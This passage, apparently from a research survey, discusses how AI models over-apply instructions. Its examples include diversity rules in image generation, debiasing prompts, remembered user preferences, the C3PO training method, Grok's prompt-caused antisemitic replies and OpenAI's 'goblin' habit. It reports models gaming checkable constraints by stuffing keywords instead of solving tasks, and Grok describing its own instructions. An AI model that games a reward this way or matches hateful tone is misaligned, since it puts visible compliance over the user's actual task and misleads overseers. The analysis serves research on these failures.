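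For comparison, they tried plain step-by-step reasoning, in which the language model is only told to think step by step before it writes the prompt. The table gives presence accuracy for DALL·E 3:

| Request | Race, "diverse groups" | Race, "irrespective" | Gender, "diverse groups" | Gender, "irrespective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no phrase | 64.90% | 64.90% | 78.36% | 78.36% |
| Phrase only | 56.63% | 56.39% | 71.68% (the duplicate row) | 69.72% |
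| Phrase and step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 62.92% | 70.00% | 71.83% |
| Phrase and stated facts | 66.09% | 60.89% | 80.22% | 78.08% |
| Phrase and retrieved facts | 68.55% | 69.46% | 77.50% | 79.25% |

Wan and colleagues describe step-by-step reasoning as a failure, which is true for gender. The language model sometimes correctly inferred that only men had taken part, and then generated a plan to change this because of the diversity instruction. But for race, reasoning alone recovered most of the accuracy lost to the diversity phrases.

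Retrieved facts worked best overall, beating step-by-step reasoning in all four columns and the plain request in three. Stated facts were less reliable, and for race with the "irrespective" phrase they did worse than reasoning alone. Writing the facts down may help because it makes explicit the attributes that the model would otherwise have to infer. Friedrich and colleagues found that image models do better when a word states an attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when the model has to infer it, as with "pope".

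The test probably overstates the gains from the retrieval version, which finds its Wikipedia passages with the same procedure that Wan and colleagues used to label the benchmark. The retrieved passages therefore come from much the same sources as the labels. The gains should be smaller for developers whose users ask about obscure events or events that Wikipedia covers badly. Wan and colleagues could not test the retrieval version on Stable Diffusion because it failed to produce meaningful images from the longer prompts.

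Every request in DoFaiR also names a historical event, so the results cannot show whether the remedy would leave enough variety in pictures of "a farmer". A rewriter that looked up facts about farmers might reproduce the demographics of whichever country its sources described.

### How an average can hide the fault

A benchmark made up only of historical requests overstates how often an unconditional rule fails in use. If the benchmark instead imitates ordinary use, its average may not show the failure at all.

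A hypothetical developer tests an image generator with 1,000 requests, of which 970 leave people's ethnicity open and 30 settle it. The developer counts a result as correct if ethnicity varies in the open requests and matches the request in the settled ones. A generator that varies ethnicity every time gets all 970 open requests right and all 30 settled ones wrong, so it scores 97 percent overall but 0 percent on the requests that needed an exception.

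If the developer adds a condition and the generator judges it correctly 95 percent of the time for both kinds of request, the overall score falls to 95 percent, while the score on the settled requests rises from 0 to 95. A developer who chose by overall score would keep the unconditional version, which gets every historical picture wrong. Even a conditional rule that handled all 30 settled requests correctly would score lower overall if it wrongly withheld variety from more than 30 of the 970 open ones.

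Small random tests make the fault still harder to find. If 3 percent of requests are settled, more than half of random samples of 20 will contain no settled requests. A sample of 100 will usually contain a few, but the developer may dismiss three bad pictures out of 100 as noise.

Scoring the two kinds of request separately avoids this problem. Combining the scores brings some of it back, even with equal weights. That is how Firefly came first in the benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues even though it over-applied variety.

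### The opposite instruction in text

Chatbot developers often give a model the opposite of the image rule, an instruction to treat social groups alike. This is right when a user asks who should get a loan, but not when the law or the facts distinguish between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tests whether models can tell these situations apart. It defines difference awareness as the ability to treat groups differently where appropriate.

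Wang and colleagues first reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models. In 32 of them, the ideal was to treat groups identically, so a model could do well by ignoring group membership. Their own suite contains eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between groups. One such question is whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize. Its counterpart replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, which either may wear.

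Four of the benchmarks are factual and cover religion by country, representation in occupations, US law and grounds for asylum. The other four require value judgments, such as whether a stereotype makes an insult more harmful. Many questions are rewordings of a smaller number of situations. The legal benchmark, for instance, expands 66 situations that one of the researchers collected by hand from case law.

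The suite has two measures:

- DiffAware is the share of the questions requiring a distinction in which the model picks the right group. A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0.
- CtxtAware takes all those correct answers and divides them by their own number plus the number of times the model wrongly singled out a group when it should have treated both alike. A model that always singles out a group scores at most 50 percent, even if it gets every question requiring a distinction right.

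Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models, as judged by a general knowledge test, tended to have higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware. Capability therefore seemed to help models avoid inappropriate distinctions, but not to make them draw appropriate ones more often.

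The researchers then added instructions that other developers had proposed for reducing bias, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Across three of the larger models, these instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. They affected the value questions most, but they also made factual answers less accurate. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, with the instruction added, answer that neither men nor women were. This is over-application in the same sense as with images, because the instruction's wording covers every answer, but its author would hardly want it to change answers about employment statistics.

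When Wang and colleagues gave models the opposite instruction, that fair treatment does not always mean identical treatment, DiffAware rose on the value questions, but CtxtAware generally fell. The models distinguished between groups more often, including when they should not have.

Two anecdotes from January 2025 show the effect outside multiple-choice tests. Gemini proposed Benedict Cumberbatch when asked to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes. Claude incorrectly answered that the US military's basic fitness standards were the same for men and women after being warned against gender stereotypes.

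### Newer models and a two-step remedy

The problem persists in models from 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the four value benchmarks to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They argue that models often can recognise relevant differences but replace a hard judgement with the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

In their remedy, the model first gives a one-word answer on whether group membership matters in the situation, then answers the question. This resembles fact-augmented intervention, except that the first step supplies no new information.

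The clearest results come from questions about whether there should be extra efforts to bring a group into an occupation. The benchmark counts such efforts as right for well-paid jobs in which a minority group is underrepresented. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on these questions. The third column follows from the other two, because each kind of question makes up half of the test:

| Method | Should distinguish | Should treat alike | Overall |
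|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.8% | 44% | 60.4% |
| Same question asked again | 63.1% | 72% | 67.8% |
| Asked again with the "unbiased" instruction | 4.8% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Two-step method | 89.7% | 14% | 51.9% |
| Two-step method, correct first answer supplied | 91.6% | 80% | 85.9% |

The "unbiased" instruction almost eliminated distinctions between groups, yet overall accuracy fell by only 8 points because the gains on one half of the test offset most of the losses on the other. Asking the question again without the instruction had a much smaller effect, so most of the change came from the instruction. (The paper's tables label the repeated question inconsistently, but the scores fit together only if it is the row given here.)

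The two-step method erred in the opposite direction. In the first step, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 96.7 percent of the questions, though it mattered in only half. Several other models decided that it mattered in every question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method moved the shortcut to the first step rather than removing it. When they supplied the correct first answer, overall accuracy rose to 85.9 percent, so GPT-5.6 Luna could usually act on the right judgement but made it unaided only about half the time.

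The method did better on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful, where it raised the overall accuracy of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, from 56.5 to 81.9 percent. It also had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. But that count favours any method that encourages distinctions, and on CtxtAware the two-step method ranked near the bottom on two of the four benchmarks.

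Zhang and colleagues also looked for the equal-treatment shortcut inside seven open models. They identified artificial neurons associated with equal treatment and others associated with recognising differences, and found that the equal-treatment neurons were usually more active by default. But this activity does not always match the models' answers. Qwen2.5-7B had a strong equal-treatment signal, yet by default it treated groups alike in only about 15 percent of the occupation questions that called for it, which a simple habit of equal treatment cannot explain.

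Reasonable people also disagree with some of the answers these value benchmarks count as correct, particularly on affirmative action. A developer who opposes it might see GPT-5.6 Luna's 4.8 percent as an improvement. Wang and colleagues' factual questions provide stronger evidence of over-application, because an instruction to avoid bias doesn't justify getting the law or the employment figures wrong.

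## Why chat models apply prompt instructions where they are irrelevant

Hardly anyone would disagree about when to follow the instruction "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It names the recipient and the kind of message, so its wording covers almost exactly the cases the user intended. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found in *RLVF* that putting feedback like this in a model's prompt also changed its replies to unrelated requests. The wording already states the limit, so the fault lies mainly in how the model applies the instruction.

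### What feedback in a prompt changes

Stephan and colleagues assembled 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some requests. They wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the rest. For each piece, GPT-4 then listed categories of request where the feedback might matter and wrote test requests in each category. One piece of feedback told the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. Its test requests were of three kinds:

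- In-scope requests, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python", should get the new treatment.
- Near-scope requests, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", look similar but should get an ordinary answer.
- Out-of-scope requests, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?", have nothing to do with the feedback. These came from an existing public collection.

The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. In the simplest test, the prompt contained the request, the feedback, and an instruction to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. They compared each reply with the one the model gave without the feedback. A program did the comparison for 14 pieces of feedback, and GPT-4 did it for the others. The scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the new reply follows the feedback much better than the old one. The researchers averaged the scores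 for in-scope requests, but averaged the absolute values for the other requests, because any change there is unwanted.

The average score, ignoring sign, was 0.677 where the feedback applied and 0.503 where it did not. A score can reflect a partial change, so the second figure doesn't mean that half of the unrelated replies changed. Ignoring the sign also inflates that figure, because chance differences between two replies add up instead of cancelling out. But the gap is small for a model that had just been told to be selective.

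Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied halved the unwanted change, to 0.246. It also reduced the wanted change, to 0.402, so the model was applying the feedback less even where it was relevant.

### How C3PO trains in the limits

Stephan and colleagues proposed a training method called C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization. It turns one sentence of feedback into training data that show both where to apply it and where not to:

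1. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope requests, and the researchers add out-of-scope requests from the public collection.
2. The model answers each in-scope request without the feedback, then revises its answer to follow the feedback. The two answers form a preference pair, with the revised one preferred.
3. The model answers the near-scope and out-of-scope requests without the feedback, and these answers stay as they are.
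4. Training makes the revised answers more likely on in-scope requests and holds the model to its original answers on the others.

After this, the prompt no longer needs to contain the feedback. The last step minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope)

*L*_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating an answer, −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y* to request *x*. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how firmly training holds the model to its old answers. *L*_DPO comes from direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on preference pairs:

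*L*_DPO = −log σ( log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here *y*⁺ is the revised answer, *y*⁻ is the first answer, π₀ is the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revised answer's probability rises relative to the first answer's, compared with their probabilities under the original model.

Stephan and colleagues show that learning from such pairs amounts to rewarding each answer by log [π⁺(*y*|*x*) / π⁻(*y*|*x*)]. This measures how much more likely the original model is to give the answer when revising to suit the feedback (π⁺) than when answering normally (π⁻). The pairs cover only in-scope requests, so only the other two losses can train the model not to apply the feedback elsewhere.

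The results bear this out. Distillation, in the table, means training the model to imitate the revised answers, without using the first answers as a contrast. The combined score is the average of the wanted change and one minus the unwanted change:

| Method | Change where feedback applies | Change where it does not | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
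| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Distillation, held to original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Training on preference pairs alone changed unrelated replies more than in-scope ones. Adding the two limiting losses reduced the unwanted change from 0.503 to 0.150, or by about 70 percent. The 30 percent reduction in overgeneralisation that the paper's abstract reports for C3PO looks modest by comparison. The added losses also somewhat weakened the effect where the feedback did apply.

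When the researchers set a stricter limit, making the model match the original's full probabilities for every next word on unrelated requests rather than just its sampled answers, it followed the feedback much less on in-scope requests. In a small trial with ten pairs of feedback, they trained a separate set of added weights for each piece and summed the two sets. The model then followed both pieces about as well as it had followed each alone.

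The test was easier for C3PO than real use would be. Its requests were new but came from the same categories as the training requests. GPT-4 also set the limits of each rule, and the person who gave the feedback might have set them differently.

C3PO seems to have had no direct retest, and later research on verbal feedback has often had other aims. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep the whole critique in the training context so that a model learns which correction goes with which criticism. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to answer differently under different feedback and tests it on maths problems. These tests show whether feedback can change the answers, but not whether unrelated answers stay the same. For newer models, the closest evidence comes from research on assistants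 that remember their users.

### Preferences that assistants remember

Some assistants store what users tell them and reuse it in later conversations, often by placing the stored text before the new request, where it works much like part of a system prompt. A stored preference for jokes then accompanies every request, including a request for a letter to a court clerk.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such preferences end up in formal letters in *BenchPreS*. They created ten fictional users, each with about 152 stored facts, including five preferences on things like tone, emojis and nicknames. Models then wrote to 39 kinds of recipient, including tax officials and bank loan officers. Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited which letters, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. One model opened a loan application with "Hey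 there, Financial Wizard!", and a letter to an insurance agent ended with the nickname Rambo.

The researchers also tried a prompt that asked models to use the preferences that suited the task and suppress the rest:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the selective prompt | Suitable preferences applied | With the selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
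| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The four models in the table applied almost the same share of suitable preferences, but their use of unsuitable ones ranged from 41 to 86 percent, so they differed mainly in how well they selected. Yoon and colleagues conclude instead that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together. That does describe Mistral 7B, which applied 38 percent of the unsuitable preferences and only 50 percent of the suitable ones. The selective prompt also helped Gemini 3 Pro far more than a similar instruction had apparently helped Mistral 7B in the RLVF tests. Gemini could evidently recognise most of the unsuitable preferences but did not ignore them by default.

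An emoji is obviously out of place in a formal letter, but it is harder to tell when a preference about content is irrelevant, because the assistant has to work that out from the situation. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. In the paper's benchmark, people and models were given one preference and one request, and chose whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the right choice was to ignore it, people did so 86 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 percent, GPT-4.1 28 percent, GPT-5 12 percent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 percent, even though the models were prompted to judge whether the preference applied. When the request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them in 75 percent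 of cases, and GPT-5 never did.

Results from four models give little support for a link between how capable a model is and how well it ignores preferences. Feng and colleagues infer that more capable models do worse, but the smallest model scored worst.

The most recent measurements cover models from 2026. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents 1,227 contrast tests, each a pair of similar cases, one inside a rule's intended scope and one outside it. The stored preference and the request are the same in both cases, and only the situation differs. In one pair, the user wants advice on what to buy at a market coffee counter, and the stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The user has plenty of credit in the first case, but in the second, the credit on their wristband covers only coffee from a self-serve urn.

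Models answered each pair in two ways. They chose from four prepared replies, and separately they wrote their own:

| Model | Chose a right reply in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote a right answer in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
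| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

A model could choose the right answer from a set of options and still not write it when answering in its own words. When the credit was low and the options included ordinary coffee, Claude Opus 5 chose it. When it wrote its own answer, it advised the user to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later. Even among the pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers at least 71.8 percent of the time.

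The written results probably overstate the problem. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well want to skip the urn, but the benchmark counts advice to do so as a mistake. The researchers also excluded answers that offered one option with the preference and another without it, though a careful assistant might reasonably give both. When they removed the stored preferences, the language model that scored the answers still gave average reliance scores between 7.5 and 16.3 out of 100. These scores are too low to explain rates above 70 percent, but they show that some matches are coincidental.

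The standard prompt already asked models to use memories only when relevant. A stricter prompt, which explained that a true preference may still not apply, lowered the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers from 71 to 54 percent, and raised the share it got right from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. This improvement was much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro's in the formal letters, perhaps because an unsuitable tone is easier to spot than a shortage of credit.

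Part of the problem can arise before the model receives anything. Many assistants use separate software to search stored memories and pass on those that seem related to the request. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) found that these systems returned many memories even when none related to the request. It scored GPT-4o-mini from 0 to 100 on avoiding personal details in its replies to such requests. Without memories, the model had hardly any personal details to add and scored 99.9. It scored 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system, which shows how much the result depends on the software.

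Better filtering would help with these requests but not with the coffee, because a coffee preference is relevant to a question about coffee whatever the user can afford. When Lu and colleagues had a classifier judge relevance from the preference and the request, it marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6 percent of pairs. *PersistBench* (2026), another benchmark, also found that models often failed by applying memories from one area of life to another, and it recommends training models to ignore memories that don't help.

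### Possible causes

None of these benchmarks was designed to find out how models acquired the tendency. Several explanations are plausible, and some have stronger evidence than others.

Instruction tuning may teach models to act on every instruction, because its training pairs probably rarely include an instruction the model should ignore. Yoon and colleagues suggest a similar gap in how developers train models to personalise their answers. Developers don't publish most of their training data, so outsiders can't easily check this. However, Stephan and colleagues note that earlier methods for training written rules into models mostly dealt with rules meant for every request.

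C3PO offers some indirect support, because adding examples of requests where the feedback did not apply greatly reduced the unwanted changes. But those examples limited a habit that the researchers had trained into the model, and the feedback was no longer in the prompt. This explanation remains a hypothesis without a direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one of them with many irrelevant instructions and responses that ignore them, and compare how the copies handle new prompts.

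Graders may also reward visible compliance, because they can easily see that a reply contains the requested bullet points but need more judgement to recognise that bullet points were out of place. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested a version of this by rewarding models during training for satisfying constraints that a program could check, such as using a keyword five times, regardless of whether the reply did the task.

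In one example, the user gave the model a maths problem about the best price for flowers and asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated those words in bold instead of solving the problem.

The researchers then added a second model that scored the overall quality of the reply. A reply that satisfied the constraints now earned a bonus of 1 if its quality score was above 7, and lost 0.5 otherwise. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. IFEval and IFBench test checkable constraints, IFBench with kinds that were absent from the training, and AlpacaEval 2 tests general helpfulness in conversation:

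| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The constraint reward improved compliance but reduced general helpfulness. The quality score restored most of the helpfulness but reversed much of the gain in compliance. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well replies answered the request with the constraints removed, and it rated the replies from before training higher. A reply that correctly follows an odd constraint will look strange to a judge who cannot see the constraint, so this comparison is less convincing than the fall on AlpacaEval 2, which does not have this problem.

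This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the reward and observed the effect. However, it concerns a related but different failure, since the user had asked for every constraint and human annotators had removed benchmark prompts in which the constraint didn't suit the task. The experiment shows that rewarding compliance can lead a model to put an instruction ahead of the task, but whether it also leads a model to apply an instruction outside its scope is untested.

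A result from Yoon and colleagues suggests that training models for compliance might encourage them to apply instructions where they are irrelevant. They compared versions of two models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning versions scored higher on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and applied more of the suitable preferences, but they also applied more of the unsuitable ones. When the prompt told the model to apply preferences selectively, Qwen3 235B made fewer mistakes with reasoning than without it, so reasoning seems to strengthen the effect of the prompt's instructions, whatever they are. Some developers similarly warn that firmly worded prompts make recent models call tools they don't need. These observations are consistent with the compliance explanation, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish it.

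The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to bear on the conversation. If someone asks for a restaurant and adds that they are vegetarian, the listener understands that the restaurant must serve vegetarian food. Another reason models apply irrelevant instructions may be that they learn from text written by people who share this expectation. They may treat a preference in the prompt as if the user had just mentioned it for a reason, even though software put it there regardless of the request.

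The human results from Feng and colleagues limit how much this assumption can explain. Their participants presumably make it in conversation too, yet they usually set irrelevant preferences aside when asked to judge them. The models were also asked to judge and mostly failed, so they lacked something the participants had.

Feng and colleagues tried to supply it with a method called RP-Reasoner, which estimates what the user wants, *i*, from the request *q* and the memories *m*:

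*P*(*i* | *m*, *q*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) · *P*(*i* | *m*)

The last factor is how likely this user is to want *i* in general, which for the fan of strong rhythms favours energetic music. The factor before it is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if they wanted *i*. Someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the method sets the preference aside. It improved the models' accuracy about users' intentions by about 35 percent and fixed nearly 80 percent of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant. The right inference therefore helps, but this doesn't establish why the models gave bad answers in the first place.

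As a language model writes, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier pieces of text it draws on. Hu and colleagues found that memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's request, even after adjusting for length. This may be how unneeded memories get into the answer, though the weights alone don't prove it or explain why training produced this pattern.

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that models treat a preference as a requirement and then reason about how to satisfy it, as the advice to find another coffee shop suggests. This would explain why models did better with prepared replies, which made it clear that setting the preference aside was an option.

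All these explanations concern text in the prompt. ChatGPT's goblins came from training and need a different one.

### What xAI found out about Grok

When a commercial chatbot gives bad answers in public, usually only the company can test whether an instruction caused them by rerunning the chatbot with and without it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X, and in 2025 xAI twice blamed Grok's prompt for offensive replies.

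In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the statements stopped after a few hours. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks on who could edit them.

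xAI did not reveal the words that someone had added, and heise found no trace of them in the published prompts. This leaves it unclear whether Grok over-applied anything. If the added text dealt only with questions about South Africa, Grok applied it far outside its scope. But DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok itself described an instruction to include this view "even if the query is unrelated". In that case, Grok did just what the person who made the change wanted. Chatbots often invent such details, so Grok's account settles nothing. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly but described no test of how the change produced the replies.

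The July incident is better documented. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI then looked for the lines responsible through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and see whether the behaviour changes. The statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, names three lines:

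- One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating the original post.

The line about tone is clearly written too broadly. It applies to every post, and for most posts this is harmless, since a joke gets a joking reply. But it also applies to a thread full of hate speech, where its author presumably did not want Grok to match the tone. xAI similarly said that the line led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts in the thread ahead of responding responsibly or refusing.

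xAI says it tested which prompt lines mattered. The passage naming them doesn't say how many posts xAI tested or how often Grok gave extremist replies with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effects were or whether one line would have been enough. xAI also says the lines made Grok set aside its "core values" to be engaging, but removing lines cannot by itself confirm that interpretation.

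xAI also blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Ablations on one model cannot support that claim. They show what a line does in that model, while another model might have followed the same line without praising Hitler. Musk himself pointed to the model in a post on 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level". Running the old prompt on several models, with and without the three lines, would show how much each contributed. xAI has the prompt and at least some of the models, but its statement mentions no such comparison.

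## How training spreads a rule beyond the cases it was meant for

xAI could change Grok's behaviour by deleting lines from its prompt. A habit from training is harder to remove, because it lies in the model's parameters, the numerical weights that produce every answer. It can also appear in conversations for which nobody trained it, as happened when ChatGPT began to mention goblins.

### How ChatGPT learned to mention goblins

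Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from OpenAI's own account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, since a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

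Mentions of the creatures increased more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, each with its own system prompt. For "Nerdy", OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

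The prompt itself explains some of this, because asking a model to be playful encourages whimsical metaphors. People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that its training was a cause.

During reinforcement learning, a model answers the same task many times. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. If the words had no effect on the score, that figure would have been roughly 50 percent. The percentage does not show how large the advantage was, but reinforcement learning can turn a small advantage into a strong habit by rewarding it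 repeatedly.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This is compatible with the 78-fold gap. For example, if mentions rose from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, both rates would double and the gap would still be 78-fold.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. The parallel rise alone doesn't prove this, because another part of training might have made mentions of creatures more common everywhere. Given the audit, the Nerdy reward is the most likely cause. Repeating the training without that reward and counting mentions of goblins would test this directly, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a run.

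### From one personality to the others

Training the model to say "goblin" more often after the Nerdy prompt adjusts parameters that also produce its answers without the prompt, and the Nerdy reward does not penalise changes in those answers. Stephan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model only on examples where their feedback applied, and its replies to unrelated prompts changed too.

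Developers can also carry a habit into new settings by reusing what the model writes. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its rollouts, the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it receives. (Instruction tuning is one form of this.)
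5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

The original condition can disappear in the fourth step. The reward depended on the Nerdy prompt, but an answer saved as a training example keeps that condition only if the developers save the prompt with it. Without the prompt, the goblin appears as part of a good answer to an ordinary request. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompts. It found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and then identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words. It does not estimate how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much from shared parameters.

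Outside commentary has mostly relied on OpenAI's account. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, compares the case to the thought experiment about an AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. The essay argues that reward signals and shared parameters are enough for a behaviour to leak from one training condition to another, without strategic reasoning by the model. OpenAI's evidence fits this. But the essay also describes the reward signals as applying outside their context, which is not quite accurate, because the reward was applied only in the Nerdy setting and its effects spread from there.

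### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered out data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

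Filtering by word can also apply a rule too broadly. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that discarded every example containing the word would have removed mostly good answers.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that it appears twice in the text OpenAI published with the Codex command-line tool. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Barron Roth, a Google employee, had posted chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used the word "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "one of the reasons" for the instruction. The logs are anecdotal, but they come from outside OpenAI and show the habit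 without the Nerdy personality.

The instruction rules out far more than the tic. It still allows Codex to mention animals to a programmer building a database of zoo animals, because they are plainly relevant. But it rules out comparing a search algorithm to foraging ants, which might help a beginner, because the relevance of the comparison is arguable. OpenAI apparently accepted this loss, and published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. It did not report how well the instruction works.

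*The Goblins Are the Paperclips* describes the fix as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That description is fair for GPT-5.5, where the cause was already in the parameters, but it leaves out that the developers removed the reward and filtered the data.

### Experiments on smaller models

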